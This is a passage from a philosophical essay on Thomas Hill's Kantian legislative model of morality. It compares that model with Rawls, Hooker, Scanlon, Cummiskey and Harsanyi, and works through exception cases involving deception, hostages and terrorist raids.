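But they could not permit every lie that seems likely to do more good than the truth. Hill credited David Hume with showing why certain rules are better for each of us if they don't allow an exception whenever someone thinks breaking them would do more good. If an honesty rule had such an exception, the customer would have no assurance, because the dealer might sincerely believe that everyone will be happier once she has bought the car. The legislators would therefore adopt a strong presumption against deception, with much narrower exceptions.

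At a later stage, the legislators can consider how people trade in used cars. Sellers usually know more than buyers, and a failing gearbox may not show on a short test drive. A dealer who never lies can still mislead a customer by keeping quiet about it. These facts support a further rule that sellers must disclose serious faults they know about. This rule belongs to Hill's third class, since nobody could see its point without knowing something about cars and the people who sell them.

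The dealer may still have to decide whether a faint rattle counts as a serious fault. Hill agreed with Aristotle that we should not expect more exactness than a subject allows, and he pointed out that we cannot keep adding rules for interpreting other rules forever. The dealer therefore has to use his judgment, and if he is honest he will probably mention the rattle.

### How Rawls, Hooker and Scanlon would choose

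Rawls, Brad Hooker and T. M. Scanlon also test principles by imagining that people choose or accept them. They might all support a ban on deception, but for different reasons.

In Rawls's "original position", people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents or circumstances. Each chooses for her own advantage, but because she might turn out to be anyone, she has to consider everyone's position. Moral ideas enter through the design of the situation rather than the choosers' motives. Hill (2007), in *Moral Construction as a Task*, acknowledged that giving the choosers nonmoral motives has theoretical advantages, but he followed Kant in giving his legislators moral ones.

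A person in Rawls's original position would oppose a rule that permits racial mockery because she might be its target and lose her self-respect. One of Hill's legislators would oppose the rule because it disrespects humanity in whoever is mocked. Rawls's principles are for designing institutions, while Hill's also cover personal conduct. According to Murphy, Rawls considered modelling all of morality on choice behind a "veil of ignorance", but dropped the idea.

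Hooker's rule-consequentialism judges acts by the code of rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted it. Hill took the theory's imagined legislators to care only about maximizing utility. They may count every effect on anyone's welfare. Hooker includes the burden of getting people to internalize the code, and he assumes that about 90 per cent of people accept it. On this view, a ban on deception is justified if teaching it does more good than teaching any alternative.

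Hill's legislators may also count effects on welfare, because valuing people gives them some reason to promote everyone's happiness. But they have other kinds of reasons, some of which limit how they may pursue welfare. Suppose a government could keep its citizens cheerful by publishing flattering figures about the economy. A rule-consequentialist who objected would have to point to harm, such as the loss of trust if people found out. Hill's legislators would object to the manipulation itself, even if no one ever found out, though an emergency might outweigh that objection.

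Hill developed this contrast in his essay "Assessing Moral Rules" (2005). In the Lindley Lecture he added that, unlike Hooker, he did not think every full justification of an act must appeal to a rule of conduct. Kant's wide duty to help others, for example, sets an end and leaves the details open.

Scanlon's contractualism is much closer to Hill's view. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles for the general regulation of behaviour that no one could reasonably reject. The people he imagines want to live by principles they can justify to one another. Someone who objects to a principle must appeal to what it would mean for a person in a certain position, such as a buyer misled by a seller, and cannot add up burdens across many people. According to Murphy, Scanlon has more recently suggested that the number of people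 affected might bear on whether it is reasonable to reject a principle, though it cannot itself be a reason for rejecting one.

Hill also required that a practice be justifiable to everyone it affects, but he differed from Scanlon over where reasons come from. Scanlon treats the idea of a reason as basic and relies on intuition to judge how strong particular reasons are, so we must identify reasons before we can find moral principles. Hill wanted to explain reasons by principles of rational choice. He suggested in 2001 that people using Kant's procedures are not supposed to rely on further intuitions about what they have reason to do.

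Hill's approach may differ less from Scanlon's in practice. Hill's legislators begin with interests in life, freedom and relief from pain, which closely resemble the reasons Scanlon would expect people to give. When these interests conflict, the legislators have to judge which matters more in cases of that type. Hill does not give them a principle that settles every such conflict, so they seem to need the kind of judgment he hoped to explain.

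### Does the procedure return only what Hill puts into it?

A theory that relies on what ideal people would agree to has to specify what makes them ideal. In his chapter in Kato and Schönrich's volume, Oliver Sensen argues that this leads to a dilemma. If the ideal conditions are not moral, it is unclear why they would produce a moral result. If they are moral, they seem to need an independent moral standard to justify them, and we could apply that standard directly.

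Sensen was discussing what Kant meant by consent, not criticizing Hill. He thinks that when Kant appeals to possible agreement, the agreement only reflects a prior standard of justice. Kant wrote that subjects could not agree to a war tax that fell on some and exempted others of the same rank. On Sensen's reading, they could not agree to it because it is unjust. But Hill's legislators face the same dilemma, since they are both ideal and hypothetical.

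Hill acknowledged that the conditions are moral. In *Moral Construction as a Task*, he denied that he was deriving principles from value-free assumptions, and said that to call humanity a basic value is just to say that we have good reasons to respect it. He compared his approach to John Locke's, in which the contracting parties already accept certain moral laws and use them to work out principles of government. By contrast, Hill read Hobbes as trying to start only from people who want to survive and satisfy their desires.

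The argument need not be circular if it starts from general values and ends with specific principles. An engineer can start from the requirement that a bridge be safe and conclude that its cables must be ten centimetres thick without arguing in a circle, because she needs facts about steel and traffic to get there. The legislators likewise needed facts about used cars to get from the value of humanity to a rule about disclosing faults.

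This reply works better for some principles than for others. Hill said that the description of murder already contains a key factor in any argument that murder is wrong, so the legislators have little to add. The legislators help more when it is unclear what respect for people requires, or when two of their values conflict.

The word "rational" creates a further risk of circularity. If a rational legislator responds to all good reasons, including moral ones, we can't know what she would choose without already knowing what is right. If she is only good at finding means to her ends, she may choose almost anything. Hill wanted something in between, so he took from Kant an older idea of a rational person, who thinks for herself, controls her impulses by reflection, and cares about acting for reasons that make sense to others too. A sceptic could reply that caring about such reasons is already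 partly moral.

Hill's procedure cannot provide an independent justification of its starting point to someone who rejects it. Hill defended the basic values partly by criticizing rival theories and partly by asking readers to find those values in their own moral thinking. He admitted that people who wanted proof might not consider this a defence at all, and that the question of circularity needed more attention than he had given it.

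Sensen also warns that appeals to ideal consent can override what people actually want. A fully rational person might consent to being pushed off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people, but hardly anyone would actually consent. Hill's legislators are less open to this objection because they choose principles and do not consent on anyone's behalf. One of these principles can require a surgeon to get the patient's own agreement before operating. The legislators might still permit the push, but anyone defending it would have to defend a principle and could not claim to be carrying out the victim's will.

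### What happens when people disagree

Suppose a journalist takes a job in a care home under a false name to film the staff mistreating residents. One conscientious person thinks the legislators would allow this because the residents cannot protect themselves and nobody else will protect them. Another thinks they would forbid it because the journalist deceives people who let her wash and dress them. Both have set aside their personal interests and care about everyone involved.

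Hill expected such disagreements. He described the legislators' point of view as a standard for "conscientious (not infallible)" decisions about principles, and in the Lindley Lecture he observed that people disagree in applying any theory. Hooker's followers, for example, have to estimate what would happen if nine people in ten accepted an untried code. Murphy adds that the answer depends on what the tenth person believes, and that there is no principled way to decide what that person believes.

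The procedure still bars both sides from appealing to the journalist's career or the owner's profits, except as examples of interests that anyone might have. If the journalist has reasoned this way, her critics can say that she is mistaken, but not that she never considered the people she deceived.

Hill's answer is convincing when people disagree because they are fallible. Real people get facts wrong and favour themselves without noticing, and no standard can prevent that. His answer is less helpful if the legislators' values do not settle the question even for someone who makes no mistakes. In his 2001 essay, Hill stipulates that the legislators have a will for or against every possible permission and prohibition, but we still don't know what they would decide about care homes. He also wrote there that they adopt a prohibition only when it is rationally necessary. Taken strictly, this seems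 to permit anything that perfectly rational people could disagree about, which would be too permissive about journalism and especially about lying.

Hill can't easily reduce the indeterminacy without making the circularity worse. He could give the legislators more values, or rank the ones they have, so that they agreed more often. But he would have to defend each addition, and a critic could fairly say that he had chosen the values to get the principles he wanted. A short list makes the starting point easier to accept but leaves more to judgment.

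### Why someone who is not legislating should reason as a legislator

In *Morality as Legislation*, Tuckness describes a politician who has just voted on an asylum bill. Before voting, she considered what would happen if the bill became law, which made sense because her vote might help make it law. She then leaves the chamber and takes a call from a donor who wants help getting a government contract. The country would be worse off if every politician did such favours, but she would be doing only one, and probably nobody would find out. It is not obvious why she should think about the effects of a general rule when she is not making one.

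Rule-utilitarians are in an awkward position because they care about producing the best actual consequences, yet tell people to consider imaginary ones. Tuckness traces the legislative way of thinking to writers such as Locke and William Paley, who believed that a benevolent God had enacted a moral code. They asked which rules such a God would choose in order to discover laws already in force. Later utilitarians kept this method but no longer assumed that God had enacted the rules.

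Murphy extends the objection to any theory that treats morality as hypothetical legislation. Real legislators can count the effects of general compliance because most people will obey the law. If I work out an ideal zoning code in my study, it would be mad to tell my neighbour that his legal extension is immoral because it violates my code. Murphy also considers a principle that would let people take someone's kidney by force to save another person's life. If everyone accepted it, we would all live in fear. Murphy asks what that fear has to do with a single forced removal in a world where most people reject the principle. He thinks we should instead compare the reasons for treating someone in a certain way with the reasons that person has to object.

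Murphy's main targets are rule-consequentialism and Scanlon, though he suggests that the whole school began with Kant. Hill can answer the question about the politician better than rule-utilitarians can, because he never claimed that right acts are those with the best consequences. On his view, the politician should think as a legislator because other people are her equals, and she owes them conduct she could justify under principles made for everyone. So she has a reason to refuse the donor even if nobody follows her example.

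Hill can also say that his case against taking kidneys does not depend on widespread fear. Forcible removal denies the victim control over his own body, whatever others accept. Murphy grants that his objection matters less when the effects of general acceptance only add to reasons that hold at any level of compliance. He could still say that those reasons are sufficient on their own and that the legislators are unnecessary. Hill's best reply is that we also need to know which exceptions a principle has, and that people judging one case at a time are likely to make too many in their own favour. The Lindley Lecture asks those who think they are too virtuous to need rules whether they can justify "systematically treating ourselves as exceptions".

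Principles that depend on empirical facts are more vulnerable to Murphy's objection, because their justification often rests on what happens when many people follow them. Hill's example of incest avoids the problem because the taboo already exists, so abandoning it would cause real harm. The problem arises when a rule would be excellent if people followed it, but hardly anyone does.

Hill considered recycling a material that almost nobody else will recycle to be admirable but not required, like the board member's protest resignation. So he did not think a practice becomes a duty merely because it would be right if everyone joined in. The legislators have to consider how many people are likely to cooperate before they require anything of those who would.

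## Exceptions when every option harms someone

Hill's legislators have their hardest task when somebody may die whatever people do. In *Making exceptions without abandoning the principle*, Hill (1991) considered cases in which terrorists threaten to kill innocent hostages and others have to decide how to respond. Allen Wood, in a review that Great Thinkers reproduces, described this as a kind of problem that people often thought Kantian ethics could not handle. For example, if the police storm the building, they may kill a hostage or a passer-by, and if they wait, the terrorists may kill everyone inside. Since Hill denied that two persons are worth twice as much as one, the police can't justify either course just by counting lives.

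Hill separated the instrumental task of finding the best way to minimize terrorist violence by morally permissible means from the moral task of working out which means are permissible. He took up only the moral task. For example, a government may be able to free hostages by making concessions, but Scheuer warns in the newspaper commentary *Terror and Morality* that a deal rewards terrorism and so encourages more of it. How much more terrorism a deal would encourage is an instrumental question. Whether the police may blow up part of the building with hostages inside is a moral question, though the answer depends partly on facts, since nobody could justify an explosion that would save no one.

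Hill also assumed that the terrorism in his cases was indefensible. He granted that some terrorists' claims to have worthy ends and justified means deserve serious consideration, but he asked only how other people may respond to terrorism.

### How a rule can have exceptions when the principle has none

The dignity principle (the formula of humanity) seems to protect the terrorist as well as the hostages, since he is a rational being too. If the principle meant that nobody may ever destroy a rational being, a police marksman could not shoot the terrorist even if the terrorist were about to kill a hostage. A rule to preserve as many rational beings as possible would allow that shot, but it would also allow the marksman to shoot a hostage whenever that would save two others.

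A Kantian can avoid both results by taking the principle to govern justification, so that we must act only in ways we could justify while valuing humanity in everyone, including the terrorist. This fits Hill's view as described in *Thinking about the Exceptions. Violence, Equality and Dignity from Kant* (Lazos, 2018), where he tentatively concludes that the dignity principle can justify exceptions to moral rules without making those rules any less categorical.

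The title of Hill's essay reflects a distinction between two levels of principle. In his chapter for Kato and Schönrich, Hill held that the Categorical Imperative is valid in all conditions, while many of the mid-level principles derived from it have exceptions. A marksman who shoots the terrorist makes an exception to the rule against killing, but he justifies the shot by the requirement to treat humanity as an end, so he makes no exception to that requirement.

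In the Lindley Lecture, Hill suggested that the rule about keeping promises may contain exceptions for when the other person releases us or when unforeseen events defeat the promise's purpose. Someone who stays home because her friend has called off their lunch has not given up on keeping promises. Killing is different because the victim still loses his life, even when there is a good reason for it.

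Lazos distinguishes two senses in which a duty can be unconditional. It can apply regardless of what the agent wants, or it can apply in all circumstances. The rule against killing can be unconditional in only the first sense, which helps explain how it can have exceptions and still be categorical. Wanting a promotion does not permit the marksman to shoot, but he may take into account that the hostage is about to die.

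### From killing the terrorist to sacrificing a hostage

Hill took the cases in order of difficulty. He began with the dignity principle and argued that a Kantian can accept exceptions to the rule against killing. He then considered responses that endanger innocent people, and finally the intentional sacrifice of innocent people to prevent terrorism. He approached these harder cases from the perspective of the legislators in the kingdom of ends.

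Such legislators value the terrorist's life, but they are making rules for a world that contains hostage-takers. They might reason that an absolute ban on killing would leave everyone who obeyed it at the mercy of anyone who did not. A narrow permission to kill someone who is about to commit murder, when no lesser force will stop him, would protect everyone who does not attack others. Unlike his victims, the terrorist can also save himself by putting down the gun.

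The hostages have no such way out, so this argument doesn't justify endangering them. It gives even less support for shooting one hostage if the terrorists offer to free the rest in exchange. The police would then be killing someone who threatens no one, as their part of a bargain.

In *A Kantian Perspective on Political Violence*, Hill (1997) rejected Kant's absolute opposition to revolution, but he thought Kantian values create strong presumptions against lawless coercion and killing, undermining social order, and treating persons as dispensable. He added presumptions against underestimating one's options, "arrogant faith in one's own judgment" and reckless simplicity in political thinking. These last three concern the person making the decision. A commander who orders an assault because he is sure that negotiation never works may be wrong to do so even if the assault succeeds.

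The presumption against treating persons as dispensable can be overridden, so it does not by itself rule out ever sacrificing a hostage. But Hill also thought the ban on murder arguably has no exceptions. On that view, if shooting an innocent hostage to satisfy terrorists is murder, the police may not do it, however many lives it would save. It matters here that Hill described his 1997 model as a framework for deliberation, not a complete decision procedure.

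### The bombing, the lie and the spy

Hill's chapter for Kato and Schönrich includes three shorter cases in which the legislators might allow an exception. In one, terrorists are massacring innocent people with chemical weapons, and a carefully targeted bombing would stop them. Legislators who value humanity would have a strong presumption against the bombing because it would kill people and might also kill bystanders. But Hill thought the same concern for humanity might justify it in extreme circumstances.

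Hill supported this by considering what the people affected could accept. He imagined that it would be reasonable for all the non-terrorists, "assessing their risks", to endorse the bombing. He thought that even the terrorists would arguably have to concede that it was right, if they could set aside their ideology and narrow interests. He meant that they could find no objection to the bombing that they would still put forward as legislators for everyone, whether or not they would actually agree to it.

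Hill's example involves targeted bombing, in which the bombers aim at the people carrying out the massacre and would be glad if nobody else came to harm. They still have reason to regret the deaths they cause. Lazos mentions a different case, the Allied bombing of German and Japanese civilians in the last months of the Second World War. Lazos thinks the best one could say for that bombing is that killing some innocent people was better than letting many more die.

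The second case is the lie to a murderer who is looking for one's friend. Kant argued in a 1797 essay answering Benjamin Constant that one may not tell such a lie. Hill's legislators, however, could make an exception to their presumption against lying in order to save the friend. In the Lindley Lecture, Hill doubted that Kant's view of the case even follows from giving absolute priority to the duty not to mistreat people. One could hold that a householder who misdirects the murderer does not mistreat him, since she denies him only help with a murder. She may still regret having had to manipulate someone, but not wish she had told him the truth.

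In the third case, a wartime spy has infiltrated an oppressive regime. Her companions are shouting racial slurs at a victim, and she joins in to keep her cover. She will soon pass on information that leads to the rescue of the victim and others. Hill thought an exception to the presumption against racial mockery arguably makes sense here because the same concerns for humanity support both the presumption and the exception, "not because of a utilitarian calculation".

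The spy's case is easier because the man she insults is one of the people she saves, so she could defend herself to him by pointing to his own rescue. If the regime were going to execute him that night, and her information could save only ten other prisoners, she would have to ask him to accept the insult for their sake. Even in Hill's version, the man is still humiliated, and if he survives, she has good reason to find him and explain.

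People can also regret doing what morality requires. Hill called it tragic when a would-be pacifist must kill in a just war, or when slaves who want to resist a brutal foreman must keep silent for the sake of their families. He thought that people who resist anyway, with some remote hope of a good outcome, may have more admirable motives than those who always calculate the odds, though he supposed that the resistance is ultimately unjustified. His presidential address to the American Philosophical Association's Eastern Division in December 2014 was on "Human Dignity and Tragic Choice" (Sayre-McCord 2014, *Tom Hill to give APA Presidential Address*).

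### One hundred hostages and their neighbours

Hill's defence of the bombing depends most on his claim that all the non-terrorists could endorse it. An invented example helps show when that claim holds. Terrorists have 100 hostages, each with a 90 per cent chance of dying if the police wait and a 10 per cent chance if they raid.

A maximizer would support the raid because it reduces the expected number of deaths from 90 to 10. But the police can justify it to each hostage without adding up deaths, because it raises her own chance of survival from 10 per cent to 90 per cent. She would have the same reason to accept it if she were the only hostage, so nobody has to accept a worse chance for the sake of the others.

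About ten hostages will probably still die, and one of them may be a woman who would have lived if the police had waited. The police could tell her family that they gave her the best chance they could, unless she was a hostage whom the terrorists were likely to release. If her risk was only 5 per cent before the raid, the raid doubled it, and the police could not answer her complaint by pointing out that the average risk fell sharply.

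Now imagine that 200 people live next to the building and the police have no time to move them. The raid will release a gas that gives each of these otherwise safe neighbours a 1 per cent chance of dying. On average, two of them will die. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one will die is about 87 per cent. The hostages' reason for accepting the raid does not apply to the neighbours, because the raid only increases their risk.

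The ambulance crew's defence of its policy suggests that we could justify the raid to the neighbours by asking what they would have accepted before anyone knew who would be a hostage. If each of the 300 people was equally likely to end up in any position, a policy of waiting gave each a 30 per cent chance of death, and a policy of raiding gave each a 4 per cent chance (an average of 12 deaths among 300 people). Each person therefore had a reason of her own to prefer raids.

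Awkwardly, this argument supports the same policy that someone trying to save the most lives would choose. When everyone has an equal chance of being in each position, each person's risk is the total number of expected deaths divided by the number of people, so lowering one lowers the other. With *N* neighbours instead of 200, the raid would kill an average of *N*/100 neighbours and save 80 hostages, so it lowers both everyone's initial risk and the total number of expected deaths exactly when *N* is less than 8,000.

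When people have unequal chances of being rescued or harmed, a policy of raiding can reduce total deaths while raising some people's risk. If the building is an embassy and its neighbours are poor families who never go inside, those families will bear the danger of every raid and never be among those rescued. Hill wanted moral reasoning to take account of each person's interests and perspective, so his legislators could ask for more protection for these families, such as gas masks or a better evacuation plan, before accepting the policy.

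Another way to defend the raid is to compare people's claims one at a time, much as Scanlon does. The raid would raise each hostage's chance of survival by 80 percentage points and lower each neighbour's by one. Any hostage therefore has a much stronger complaint than any neighbour, and the defence doesn't require adding complaints together. But the comparison would be the same with 20,000 neighbours, when the raid would kill about 200 of them to save 80 hostages. It is hard to believe that legislators who value everyone's life would adopt that policy. If they reject it, they must think the number of neighbours matters in some way.

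The police could appeal instead to the neighbours' duty to help. Hill thought that valuing humanity gives us some reason to prevent others from mistreating people, and a small risk may be a fair contribution when somebody else faces almost certain death. But the police, not the neighbours, decide how much the neighbours contribute. The appeal is most convincing when the same policy would protect the neighbours if they were ever taken hostage, and when the police do what they can to reduce the danger to the neighbours.

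Hill does not say exactly why the non-terrorists would endorse the bombing, so his example may rely on any of these arguments. If the terrorists might use their chemical weapons on anyone in the area, the bystanders have much the same reason as the hostages to want the terrorists stopped. His claim is weaker if some bystanders were in no danger until the bombing began.

### Does concern for humanity conceal a calculation?

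Lazos raises a worry about any Kantian who lets a looming catastrophe override a principle. Such a Kantian seems to have decided by weighing consequences, and Lazos asks what would stop her from doing the same in less extreme cases. Her principles might then become rules of thumb, or rigid rules that she professes in public while privately making exceptions. Lazos doesn't direct this worry at Hill by name. He agrees with Hill that a Kantian can make exceptions, but argues for it differently.

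Lazos starts from Kant's point that the victim of a lying promise cannot share the deceiver's end. He thinks that violence makes it impossible for someone to agree or refuse, and so destroys the moral equality that people need in order to assent to one another's actions. Without those conditions, some duties no longer bind. The householder can lie to the murderer because the murderer's violence has removed the relation in which she would owe him the truth. She does not need to weigh the lie against her friend's life.

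This avoids the appearance of a calculation, but it applies most clearly to attackers. The neighbours have done no violence to the hostages, and the man the spy insults has done none to her, so they have given no one a reason to treat ordinary duties towards them as suspended. Hill's account does apply to such people, because he asks whether they could accept the exception as legislators. It also explains the regret more easily, because Hill thinks the presumption still counts against the act, whereas it is unclear what anyone should regret about breaking a duty that has lapsed.

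The chapter *Moral Objections and the Categorical Imperative* interprets the kingdom of ends differently, giving more weight to what people actually think. On this account, coercing someone over his sincere moral objections always affronts his dignity, even when those objections are mistaken, because he can no longer regard himself as an autonomous lawgiver. Coercion may still be justifiable when people cannot avoid or resolve the conflict in any other way, since no one's dignity matters less than anyone else's. A neighbour who refuses to accept the danger therefore has a complaint even if a perfectly rational legislator would have approved the raid. Hill's test depends on what she could accept, so it may lead the police to pay too little attention to her actual refusal.

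We can test whether Hill's legislators are secretly calculating by giving them two plans with the same risks and expected deaths. One is the raid, in which the gas gives each of the 200 neighbours a 1 per cent risk of death. In the other, the police choose two neighbours by lot and hand them to the terrorists, who will kill them and in return treat the hostages so much better that each hostage's risk of death falls to 10 per cent. Before the lottery, each neighbour faces the same 1 per cent risk as in the raid. Both plans lead on average to two deaths among the neighbours and ten among the hostages.

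Risk alone would not give Hill's legislators a reason to object to the lottery while accepting the raid, but they also have a strong presumption against treating persons as dispensable. The lottery treats two people as dispensable because, once the police have drawn their names, they stop protecting them and deliver them to their killers. During the raid, the police can continue to protect every neighbour, and the raid succeeds even if the gas harms nobody.

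Some philosophers would explain this difference with the doctrine of double effect, which Lazos traces to Thomas Aquinas. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm that she foresees but does not intend. Lazos objects that intentions are often obscure even to the person who has them, and that some justified exceptions involve killing an attacker intentionally. Hill's legislators need not rely on hidden intentions here, because they can forbid the police to hand innocent people over to killers, an act anyone can observe.

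This gives Hill a good answer to the charge that his exceptions are only calculations, since counting deaths alone would treat the two plans alike. It doesn't prove that he can avoid weighing consequences altogether. If the lottery would save 10,000 hostages, the legislators have to decide whether the presumption against treating people as dispensable still holds. A presumption that never gives way is an absolute ban. If it gives way once enough lives are at stake, the number of lives determines the answer, and Hill did not say how large that number must be. He could reply that numbers help to show how grave an emergency is without measuring what the people in it are worth. That reply is consistent with his account but leaves the hardest decisions to judgment.

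### When the legislators could accept a loss

Hill does not give a single list of conditions for a justified exception, but his cases suggest several. One is that the loss must be necessary. If the police in the raid had time to evacuate the neighbours, they could not justifiably skip the evacuation for convenience. Hill's spy joins in the mockery only as a "temporary necessity", and Hill's presumption against underestimating one's options also helps limit exceptions to necessary losses.

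The police would also need a different justification if they were storming the building to recover stolen gold. In Hill's cases, the exception rests on the same concern for humanity that supports the rule, but gold has only a price. The legislators can't accept a danger to the neighbours' lives merely because the gold is valuable.

The exception must also be a principle that the people who lose by it could accept as legislators. A government could not defend using the most dangerous gas only in poor districts, where residents are unlikely to sue. Families there could endorse this only if they regarded their own lives as less important than other people's. They could more easily accept a rule that exposed every district to similar risks and protected everyone who might be taken hostage.

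An act may be absolutely prohibited even when it is necessary and has a good purpose. Hill thought the prohibition of torture arguably holds without exception, so the police could not torture the terrorists' children to make the parents surrender. If a neighbour dies in a raid that met all these conditions, her death still matters, and the people who ordered the raid should tell her family honestly how she died and look for a safer way to carry out the next raid.

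## Would the legislators maximize after all?

Hill's legislators could let the police storm the terrorists' building, but so could somebody who only wanted to keep the number of deaths down. This raises the suspicion that legislators who care about everybody will end up maximizing. Cummiskey (1996), in *Kantian consequentialism*, supports this suspicion with an argument about value: anyone who prizes rational nature as Kant did should preserve as much of it as possible. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher Derek Parfit argue instead from procedure, trying to show that people choosing principles under suitable conditions would pick the ones with the best results. Hill needs separate answers to these arguments, because Harsanyi doesn't appeal to dignity and Cummiskey's main argument doesn't involve an imagined choice.

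### Cummiskey's argument from the worth of rational beings

Consequentialists judge conduct by its results. Cummiskey thinks that Kant was not a consequentialist, but that Kant's premises should have made him one. Cummiskey derives consequentialism only after chapters on duty, objective ends and rational nature, and a Kantian can accept much of the argument in those chapters.

The argument begins with rational choice. A woman who decides on reflection to learn the cello treats playing it as worth her effort because she has chosen it for reasons. She therefore has to treat her capacity to choose as the source of that worth, and she can't consistently deny that other people's capacity to choose gives worth to their ends. So rational nature has value whether or not anyone wants it, and everyone has a reason to care about it in everyone.

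The next premise is that the capacity for rational action ranks above happiness, since happiness matters because rational beings pursue it. The bookseller Powell's synopsis of the book describes this as the view that rational nature is more important than "mere pleasures and pains". Unlike an ordinary utilitarian, a maximizer who accepts this ranking would not drug a town into stupid contentment or kill a man to cure any number of other people's headaches.

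Cummiskey holds that we value rational nature by promoting it, first by keeping rational beings alive and able to act, and then by helping them with their ends. He also holds that all rational beings count equally. Suppose a dam is about to burst, and an engineer can save two villagers only by opening a gate that will drown a third. If all three matter equally and she ought to preserve rational beings, she should open the gate. On this view, she does not treat the third villager as a thing with a price, because she sacrifices him only for people with the same dignity. A Kantian who thinks she may never sacrifice an innocent person needs a further argument for that ban, and Cummiskey finds none that works.

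### The premise that Hill rejects

Hill could accept much of this. He too gives humanity a special value, and he thinks everyone has some reason to prevent mistreatment and to promote other people's happiness. But he rejects the step from "all count equally" to "two count for twice as much as one", which assumes the commensurability he denied in the Lindley Lecture.

This step is easy to miss because equality sounds like a relation between amounts. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Can't Kant Count?*, points out that no person has more or less value than another, but that it is a further claim to say two people have "equal value" in the sense that one could replace the other. He thinks Kant meant to rule out that further claim. A father of twins may love neither more than the other, but if one dies, he won't think that the birth of another child makes up for the loss. If persons can't replace one another,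 the engineer has no unit of value in which two villagers are worth more than one.

Dean (2000) argues in *Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism* that Cummiskey's mistake comes earlier, when he identifies what has value before asking what a rational agent should choose. Dean thinks that for Kant, we can't identify what has value independently of what a rational agent would choose. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Value of Humanity in Kant's Moral Theory*, Dean later argued that a mistake about value also underlies Christine Korsgaard's view that other people's ends have the same status as one's own. If Dean is right, we can't calculate the total value of three villagers before asking what the legislators would choose. But his reply doesn't settle what they would choose, and it fits Hill imperfectly because Hill's legislators begin with a value.

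Other critics think Cummiskey misrepresents Kant. *Kant and Consequentialism (Reflections on Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism)* (2018) argues that Kant cared about consequences but never made them the criterion of moral action. *Reconsidering David Cummiskey's 'Kantian Consequentialism'* finds that Cummiskey combines a theory of value very like Kant's with radically different conclusions, and doubts that this is the best reconstruction of Kant's thought. These objections are of little use to Hill, because he departed from Kant's texts himself and Cummiskey already admits that Kant drew other conclusions.

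It is also not enough for Hill to reject the addition of worths. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a consequentialist idea of respect that doesn't require adding worths. Each person's good has an equal claim on us, so we respect people by doing the most we can to advance it. Someone who refuses to manipulate one man may leave several others worse off than necessary, and they can question whether that refusal respected them. To answer them, Hill has to rely on his other claims, that a person's status limits what anyone may do to her even for the sake of others, and that our acts do more than affect the future.

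In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, Cummiskey (2011) replies to a similar idea from Korsgaard. She holds that an action is an act done for a purpose, and that what matters is whether doing that act for that purpose makes a good reason. She denies that the function of an action is to produce something. Cummiskey grants that if she is right, consequentialism is no longer the default and absolute limits are not paradoxical. But both sides can then ask which reasons are good. Kant thought that everyone must have other people's happiness as an end, and that stricter duties limit how we may pursue it. Cummiskey says the claim about stricter duties "needs to be shown and not just assumed". Hill would have trouble objecting, since he doubted that Kant had adequate grounds for always putting the strict duties first.

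Cummiskey adds that maximizing passes the test that the lying promise failed, since if everyone promotes the good, there will be more of it. A Kantian might object that moral principles must be public, and that the best results might come about if people did not believe in maximizing. Cummiskey responds by imagining a demon who will destroy humanity unless we all take a drug that makes us accept different moral principles. He finds it an open question whether the Categorical Imperative would also require us to stop believing in it by taking the drug.

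So he asks why a member of the kingdom of ends couldn't adopt a consequentialist principle, and he thinks a similar question is still open about Rawls's contract. To answer him, Hill has to show that the way legislators choose would lead them to principles that aren't consequentialist, not merely that principles come from legislators. Harsanyi offers a simple argument that it wouldn't.

### Harsanyi's equal chances

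In papers from 1953 and 1955, Harsanyi tried to separate people's moral preferences from their selfish ones. He proposed that a person's moral preferences are those she would have if she thought she had an equal chance of being in anyone's position, with their tastes as well as their circumstances. She then faces a gamble, and under the standard theory of rational choice, a rational gambler maximizes expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability.

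If a rule gives *n* people the utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on up to *u*ₙ, and a chooser has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them, her expected utility is the average, (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*. So if she simply does the best she can for herself, she will pick the rule with the highest average utility, which also has the highest total if the population is fixed. Harsanyi took utilities from people's choices among gambles, so they already reflect how much people dread a loss, and it does not help to object that she ought to be cautious.

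Suppose 1,000 people live in a valley, each with a field by the river. During a flood they can open a sluice onto the lowest field, which belongs to Ruth. She would lose 100 units, and each of the other 999 people would gain one unit because their cellars would stay dry. The total gain would be 999 − 100 = 899 units. Harsanyi's chooser has one chance in a thousand of being Ruth, so the chooser expects to gain 0.999 units and lose 0.1, a net gain of 0.899, and therefore opens the sluice. Yet Ruth's complaint against opening it is a hundred times as strong as any neighbour's complaint against keeping it shut.

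Suppose the units can be transferred like money, and each of Ruth's 999 neighbours gives her 0.101 of a unit. She receives 100.899, which leaves everyone in the valley, including her, exactly 0.899 better off. Without the payment, 0.899 is only the average gain, because 999 people gain 1 each and Ruth loses 100. Harsanyi's chooser has no reason to prefer the rule with the payment, since both rules have the same average, but Hill's legislators do, because they can justify the flooding to Ruth by what it does for her only if she receives the payment.

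Rawls also made his choosers ignorant of who they were, but he denied that they should assume equal chances, because they have no evidence for them. Since they are permanently settling the basic institutions they will live under, he thought they should protect themselves against the worst position. A chooser that careful would keep the sluice shut. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people can't live by thinking only about the worst that might happen. Someone with a dull job in New York would have to refuse a good one in Chicago because the plane might crash. Harsanyi seems right that a legislator should consider the odds if she is gambling, but Hill has the better reply that she isn't.

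### Setting aside who one is

In his chapter for Kato and Schönrich, Hill has the legislators "abstract from personal differences", and a person can leave a fact out of her reasons while still knowing it. A teacher might see her nephew's name on an examination paper, for example, and mark it on its merits anyway. She would have to guess at the chances only if the names were covered and she had to bet on which paper was his. Hill's legislators also set aside facts they still know, so they don't need to guess at the chances either.

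Harsanyi's chooser considers what she stands to gain, given that she might be anyone, so Ruth's loss of 100 lowers the chooser's own prospects by 0.1. Hill's legislator has to consider whether the people of the valley can justify the rule to whoever owns the lowest field, and for that owner the loss is still 100. So Hill's legislators refuse to combine the gains and losses of 1,000 people into the prospects of one, as Harsanyi does. Hill said in the Lindley Lecture that our moral decisions are "not determined by any idea of aggregate welfare over time", and he rejected a point of view concerned only with maximizing expected utility. He didn't name Harsanyi or Cummiskey there, so this application of his view is an inference.

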